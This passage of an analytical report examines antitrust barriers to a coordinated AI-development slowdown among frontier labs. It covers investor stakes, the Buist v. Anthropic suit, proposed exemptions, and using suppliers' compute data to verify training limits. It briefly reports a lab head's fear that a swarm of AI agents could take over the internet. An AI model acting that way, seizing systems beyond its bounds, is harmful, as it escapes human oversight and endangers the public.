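| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside merger rules | Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not since gained control |

The CMA closed all three cases before assessing whether the partnerships harmed competition. Its reason for closing the Amazon case, that Anthropic's sales were below the minimum for a review, would probably not apply to a new deal today because those sales have grown so much.

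The Microsoft decision is more informative about a pause. The CMA believed that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's commercial policy without controlling the lab or holding a majority of votes. It took into account OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's compute, which it noted had recently fallen. It didn't consider whether Microsoft could make OpenAI start or end a pause.

US officials have since shown little interest in challenging these stakes. In March 2026, White House official Ryan Baasch said that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now" and counted at least five frontier labs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But the number of labs doesn't show how independent they are, because the same few companies supply and partly own several of them.

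Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study when she chaired the agency, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about, Lichtenberg reported. The FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives a few weeks earlier, but that was for an investigation of AI safety, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

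### Can investors without votes influence a pause?

Owning shares gives these investors very little direct power over a pause. At Anthropic, the law may give nonvoting shareholders a vote on narrow matters, such as a change that harms the rights of their shares, but ordinarily not on a decision about training. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors. SpaceX's founder, Musk, holds 85.1 percent of its votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), so Google couldn't outvote him.

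IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* listed Google executive Donald Harrison among SpaceX's directors in May. A director can argue for or against a pause at xAI and would probably hear about one early. But directors owe their duty to SpaceX, not to Google, and normally have to recuse themselves when the two companies' interests conflict.

Business deals can give a nonvoting investor more influence than its shares do. In 1997 Microsoft bought $150 million of nonvoting Apple stock, a purchase that Lichtenberg compares with the stakes in Anthropic. As part of the same agreement, Apple made Internet Explorer the default web browser on Macs. Microsoft could get this without voting rights because Apple needed its money and its Office software.

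In its prospectus, Anthropic describes a similar dependence, warning that cloud providers may put the computing needs of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested," ahead of its own. That description fits Amazon and Microsoft, which both own part of OpenAI. If Anthropic paused, they could offer their next chips to OpenAI and leave Anthropic waiting when it wanted to resume. The cloud companies can also see some of Anthropic's prices and contract terms because they sell Claude through their marketplaces.

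Suppliers can also use money. Google and Amazon have tied some of their funding for Anthropic to milestones, as Rijo reported. Amazon's report to the government in June also helped cause a withdrawal that no shareholder had the power to order.

The stakes therefore matter mainly because they change how suppliers would want to use the influence they already have. Based on the earlier figures, if Anthropic paused alone, Microsoft would have little reason to press it to resume, while Amazon would have a strong reason to do so. If OpenAI and Anthropic planned to pause together, both suppliers would stand to lose, with no gain at the other lab to offset the loss.

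Antitrust law may discourage shared owners from using that influence to slow labs down. US merger law exempts people who buy shares solely as an investment, but they can lose the exemption if they use the shares to reduce competition. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to push those companies to produce less coal for the sake of the climate. The managers denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

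An investor that urged both OpenAI and Anthropic to train more slowly, even for safety reasons, could face a similar antitrust claim. Urging one lab to keep going would be less risky, because it would not reduce competition. Antitrust law could therefore make investors with stakes in both labs more willing to argue against a pause than for one.

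## The 2026 proposals for a joint slowdown and the antitrust suit against it

In 2026 the heads of the leading labs publicly argued that the industry should slow down together, an idea that a shared investor might be afraid to suggest in private. Six days after Amodei published the main proposal, subscribers to the labs' products filed an antitrust suit over it.

### From a conditional offer to a draft law

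In June, Anthropic called for the option to pause and said it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did too. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July, senior employees of several labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees asked for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development.

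Amodei's essay of 12 September went further. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the hack of Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. If slowing down gained a year or two, Amodei wrote, researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. His plan had three steps:

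- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts with the access of an employee would check whether a lab follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs the other labs, and Amodei thought some forms of it would need government support to be legal.
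- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, so he was proposing a slowdown rather than a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day.

On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast a lab may develop its models.

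Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, outlined a law with five elements. Labs would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace progress at the frontier. Amodei described Anthropic's recent actions as first steps towards following such a law voluntarily, and hoped to formalise them over time. A lab can adopt the first three elements alone without falling far behind, but it would need its rivals' cooperation most for the other two.

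Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

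Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

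| Proposal | What a lab does alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Nothing | A pause, if all frontier competitors verifiably pause |
| Amodei, September | Admits embedded evaluators | Common standards and limits on pace |
| White House accord, September | Applies safety controls and accepts audits | Nothing on pace |
| Amodei, November | Delays one model's pretraining and takes other voluntary steps | A law that binds every frontier lab |
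| Altman and Brockman, November | Nothing on pace | Agreed limits on capability |

Apart from Anthropic's temporary delay, none of the unilateral promises restricts speed. Each lab has been willing to let inspectors in on its own, but wants other labs to join it before it slows down.

### Why labs prefer a joint rule

A model by the economist Li Gan, whose simulation of a single lab came up earlier, illustrates some of the reasons. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three labs, each choosing what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. The labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

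If they avoid one, each lab has a business worth, say, 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize. If all three are level, each has a one-in-three chance, but a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance.

Suppose one lab considers taking a month longer. The delay lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because its profits arrive later, and by another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. Let *h* be the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise if all three labs took the extra month. One lab's delay achieves only a third of that, so it slows down only if

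***h* / 3 ≥ 0.25 + 2.5, or *h* ≥ 8.25**

If a rule delays all three labs together, their odds of winning stay the same and they get the whole safety benefit. They then gain from the extra month whenever

***h* ≥ 0.25**

A month's delay can therefore be worthwhile if all the labs take it together, yet leave any lab that takes it alone worse off. For the same reason, a voluntary pledge to follow the common pace wouldn't last. Once all the labs had slowed down, each would gain by speeding up again.

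| | Share of compute for research on stronger models | Months to the finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One lab follows the common rule and the others don't react | 0.06% at one lab, 50% at the others | 69 for one lab, 18 for the others | 61% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| A common rule without that limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

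The 61 percent figure is calculated from Gan's formula, which averages the three labs' hazards. In the model, rivals partly follow when one lab slows a great deal, so the risk would fall somewhat further. Gan still concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

In this model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could still make development safer. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent, even though the labs would respond by racing harder.

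Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace without any lab having to promise it. But in practice publication takes time, labs would be tempted to withhold their best findings, and foreign rivals could also read what was published.

None of these percentages is a forecast. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs devote half their compute to research, then set the prize's reward for speed so that the model would produce that result. If the risk at full speed were below about 12 percent, no reward for speed would reproduce the assumed race. The model can show how competition might defeat restraint by a single lab, but it isn't independent evidence that competition is this strong.

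The model also excludes customers' payments from a lab's payoff and assumes that labs have no bills. Sixty-nine months is almost six years, but on the earlier estimate, Anthropic's money would last a little over four years if its revenue never grew. The labs might agree that a long slowdown was worthwhile and still be unable to finance it.

The common rule is the pace that would be best for the labs, and Gan doesn't count what customers lose while they wait for better models. Competitors who choose a common pace to maximise their joint profits look a lot like a cartel to an antitrust lawyer.

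### When an agreement between competitors is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bars only agreements that restrain trade. A lab that decides by itself to slow down therefore does not violate Section 1, even if it hopes others will follow.

Courts treat some agreements as automatically (*per se*) illegal. Competitors who fix prices, limit output or divide up customers can't defend themselves by showing that their prices were reasonable or their motives good. For most other agreements, courts apply the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, for example by leading to a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved the same benefits in a less restrictive way.

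A pact to slow AI doesn't fit clearly into either group. It isn't an ordinary limit on output, because the labs could still sell as much as they liked at any price. But the labs compete heavily on the quality of their models, so a plaintiff could argue that holding back better models is no different from holding back goods.

The Justice Department brought a similar case in 1969, when it accused American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the alleged agreement kept cars dirtier than they might have been. The labs say their agreement would make AI safer, but this difference may not help them much in an American court.

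The difficulty is a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society barred its members from competing on price and argued that engineers who bid against each other would cut corners and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider this argument. A defendant may argue that its agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous, because that question is for Congress.

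The claim that labs must slow down because racing is unsafe comes close to the engineers' argument. The labs would do better to argue that customers want models they can trust, that no lab can provide this trust alone, and that a disaster at one lab would ruin the market for all of them. A court might accept this argument for common safety tests, but it would be harder to make for a limit on speed.

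Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways in which labs might work together, from sharing reports of accidents to a joint pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. The legal risk probably rises roughly in this order:

| Agreement | What the labs stop competing on | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Share accident reports and safety methods | Very little | Rule of reason, and usually lawful if they don't exchange prices or product plans |
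| Test each other's models and write common standards | Some choices about design | Rule of reason, with more risk if the standard shuts out a smaller rival |
| Pause when a model crosses an agreed danger threshold | The next model, for a time | Uncertain |
| Limit how fast any model may improve | The quality of every new model | The greatest risk of automatic illegality |

The White House accord remains near the top of the table because it does not limit the speed of AI development. The proposals that would have the largest effect in Gan's model are at the bottom.

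### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in federal court in Northern California on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of a subscription. They want a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

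The plaintiffs complain that the labs took a "shortcut" and chose "collective restraint" over "individual accountability," as Huamani reported. They don't object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They also don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they may not need to.

They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Their evidence is a series of public statements:

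1. On 12 September Amodei proposed the slowdown. He wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between labs, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).
2. The three other chiefs responded in agreement that day.
3. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.
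4. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun several weeks earlier.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They argue that his request for a waiver shows the labs knew the law was a problem, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

Most of this is weaker than it looks. The chiefs welcomed the idea but did not commit to it, and their statements set no speed, date or penalty. Competitors often say similar things because they face the same problem. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint cannot rest on such parallel behaviour alone and must allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible.

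Passengers made a similar claim against Delta and AirTran over baggage fees, relying partly on what executives had said in calls with investors. A judge let that case go forward, but the airlines eventually won because the evidence didn't show an agreement.

Lehane's remark is the most useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms that the companies were talking privately. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could get documents showing what the companies discussed. Talks about when each lab would start its next training run could be very damaging to the labs, while even weeks of talks about testing methods would do them little harm.

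The plaintiffs would also have to prove that they lost something. They sued six days after the essay, before any joint limit could have made their subscriptions noticeably worse, and AI kept advancing quickly that autumn. Anthropic's later delay doesn't help prove a loss unless the plaintiffs can link it to an agreement. An injunction would be easier to justify on this point, because a court can forbid harm that is only threatened.

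No ruling in the case is known as of early December 2026.

The damages could still be manageable. If ten million subscribers each paid $20 a month during a six-month slowdown, and a jury decided that the slowdown had made their subscriptions worth 10 percent less, their loss would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. Under US law, each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount and can't make the others pay a share, so a careful lab would have to plan for the full $360 million.

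That is much less than the $7 billion to $28 billion in revenue that Anthropic might forgo in a six-month halt. But the labs' business customers spend far more than subscribers, and those who buy directly could sue too. In the test for keeping a promise, any damages a lab expected to pay for joining a slowdown would go on the same side as V and K.

Even if the suit fails, it could also discourage labs from making conditional promises. A lab that publishes a promise to pause if its rivals do has not yet made an agreement with them. If the rivals then make matching promises, a plaintiff can describe the documents as an offer and an acceptance. Matching the conditions more precisely makes the promises more believable, but it also strengthens the evidence against the labs.

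### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for certain conversations between labs, while Altman thought OpenAI could begin without one. They may both be right, because they may have meant different activities. The lawyer Evan Miller, writing in Law360, thinks that current law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). That supports Altman on common tests, but it doesn't settle whether labs could agree to limit the speed of development without a waiver.

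The request also seems to have grown. AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration objects that the leading companies want to protect themselves from competition.

The suspicion is reasonable. If every lab improves at the same limited rate, the leading company keeps its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," and a company behind the leaders might fear that they would keep that advantage. A rich lab could also afford to comply with new safety rules more easily than a small one. But a limit that applied only at the frontier would let smaller labs catch up, so the effect depends largely on how Congress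 or the agencies wrote it.

Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy," although his White House produced the accord two weeks later.

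Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Hanley and Rao (2026), like the administration, distrust the labs, and in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* they call the request for an exemption "a ruse." Even so, they want safety talks to go ahead under a suitable structure until Washington provides better leadership.

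Felstead makes the fullest case for changing the rules. A cautious company may avoid useful cooperation because it fears an investigation, even if it would eventually win. An article in Lawfare calls this effect dangerous in a field where competition already encourages developers to cut corners. Another Lawfare article uses the 2023 open letter, which called on all labs to pause, to illustrate how little appeals achieve while each lab believes it is more careful than the rest.

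Felstead suggests new laws modelled on those for joint research and information sharing. The existing law on joint research requires courts to judge research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the members notify the government. But it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, so it would suit a shared safety laboratory much better than a promise to stop training.

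In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One recalled "a long history" of industries that set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and worried that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, other social goals would soon follow. A third thought explicit coordination did need an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope.

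The experts who wanted guidance suggested that labs ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The FTC can give advisory opinions. Getting guidance from an agency would be faster than passing a law, and the agency could set conditions or change its mind. But a favorable letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop customers from suing, so it would not have prevented a case like *Buist*.

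The agencies also currently have no general guidance on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their 2000 guidelines in 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public whether to write new ones. A former FTC general counsel called the inquiry "timely and welcome" in a comment for the Mercatus Center.

Guidance is probably enough for shared tests and accident reports. A binding limit on speed would carry much less antitrust risk for the labs if Congress imposed it, because a lab that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its competitors. Competitors are also generally free to lobby for a law together. Amodei's November proposal takes this approach. A court can also enforce a law against a lab that breaks it, while an exemption might not make the labs' promises enforceable. If labs make an illegal agreement, none of them can sue another for breaking it.

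### Could suppliers pass messages between labs?

Competitors can reach an illegal agreement without meeting. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker wanted to know that its competitors would do the same, and Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them. The FTC found that this amounted to an agreement among the makers, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2000. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the retailer as the hub.

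Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia could play that part in AI, because each deals with both OpenAI and Anthropic. They know roughly how much capacity each lab has ordered and when it will arrive, which helps them estimate when that lab can train a much larger model. If Nvidia told OpenAI that Anthropic would postpone its next order provided OpenAI did too, and both labs then postponed their orders, a court could treat the three companies as parties to one agreement.

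Antitrust law allows ordinary business decisions, such as a supplier planning around all its customers' orders or two labs each deciding to buy less. The plaintiff needs evidence that the labs relied on each other's assurances.

No supplier is known to have carried such messages, and the *Buist* plaintiffs rely on what executives said publicly. Google, one of the defendants, is also a supplier to Anthropic and one of its largest shareholders. The plaintiffs might argue that these ties gave the companies more chances to coordinate. The ties are weaker evidence of a motive, because an investor with stakes in two labs may lose more if both slow down than if only one does.

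The labs and their suppliers also meet in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it included three large suppliers of compute and their customers. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead found very few public details of how the agreement works. Publishing clear rules about what members may not discuss would protect them in court and reassure outsiders.

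Courts treat a supplier's deal with a single lab separately from an agreement between rival labs. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send their claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Even if the antitrust claim had succeeded, it would not have shown that OpenAI had made an agreement with a rival.

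### Could suppliers help check a slowdown?

A supplier knows how many chips a lab has and how much power they use. This knowledge could make suppliers a channel for collusion, but it could also help inspectors check whether a lab is keeping a promise to limit its training. Even if the lab hides its research plans, it can't easily hide its use of a data centre from the company that owns it.

Suppose a lab rents 300 megawatts of capacity from one supplier, 200 from another and 100 from a third, for a total of 600. It has agreed to use no more than 150 for training and research. If serving its customers takes about 350, the remaining 250 is 100 more than the limit, and the lab has to explain the difference. No single supplier could have noticed this, because each sees only the capacity it rents to the lab.

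Someone other than a rival lab would have to add up the suppliers' figures. Felstead lists the exchange of competitively sensitive information among the antitrust risks of collaboration, and a competitor's compute use is clearly sensitive. The suppliers could report to an independent evaluator, who would tell the other labs only whether each had stayed within its limit. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would be well placed to do this because they could compare the suppliers' totals with what they saw inside the lab.

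Even then, suppliers' figures would be better for detecting a large hidden training run than for proving that research had slowed. The chips that serve customers can also train models, and the two uses may be hard to tell apart from outside. A lab could improve its methods without using much more compute. It might also have its own data centres, as Google does, and the totals would miss the work done there.

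Suppliers aren't neutral either. Microsoft might be more willing to report a violation by Anthropic than one by OpenAI, in which it owns a much larger stake. Amazon would have the opposite bias. An evaluator could check both companies' reports against electricity records, and contracts could give it the right to audit a supplier's meters. The accord doesn't go this far, though Nvidia's signature does bring one large chip maker into a system of audits.

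### What a lab would still owe

A joint rule would do much more to protect a lab's sales than to reduce its bills. In the earlier example, in which Anthropic stops training for six months, it would use $19.5 billion of its cash if it paused alone and lost a fifth of its revenue, but $12.8 billion if its rivals also paused and it kept all its customers. Its compute bill would be $35.4 billion in both cases.

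In one respect, a joint slowdown could make the contracts more expensive to settle, because suppliers would find fewer customers for unwanted capacity if every lab had spare chips. In the earlier example, OpenAI could settle a $60 billion bill for $15 billion because Oracle could rent the capacity to others for $45 billion. If a joint slowdown cut that rental value to $20 billion, the settlement would cost $40 billion.

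The chips would at least be less likely to train a rival's model. A joint rule therefore raises D, the harm a lab averts by slowing down, and lowers V by protecting the lab's revenue, but it also makes the lab's capacity harder to pass on.

How the labs adopt the rule also matters:

| | Private agreement | Law or government order |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an antitrust suit | High for a limit on speed | Low |
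| Can someone make a rival comply? | Not through the courts if the agreement is illegal | Yes |
| Minimum payments to suppliers | Still due | Probably still due, unless the contract excuses the lab |

A contract may excuse a customer when the government makes performance impossible. But a limit on training wouldn't stop a lab from accepting chips, paying for them or using them to serve customers, so a supplier could argue that the lab could still meet its obligations. A law could settle this by letting labs postpone some payments while a limit applied, though suppliers would then worry about how to pay their own lenders.

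The labs could also ask their suppliers to include a clause in new contracts that postpones payments during any slowdown required by law. Each lab would have to negotiate this separately. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed among themselves on how much payment relief to offer, they could face an antitrust suit of their own, because they would be competitors setting terms together.
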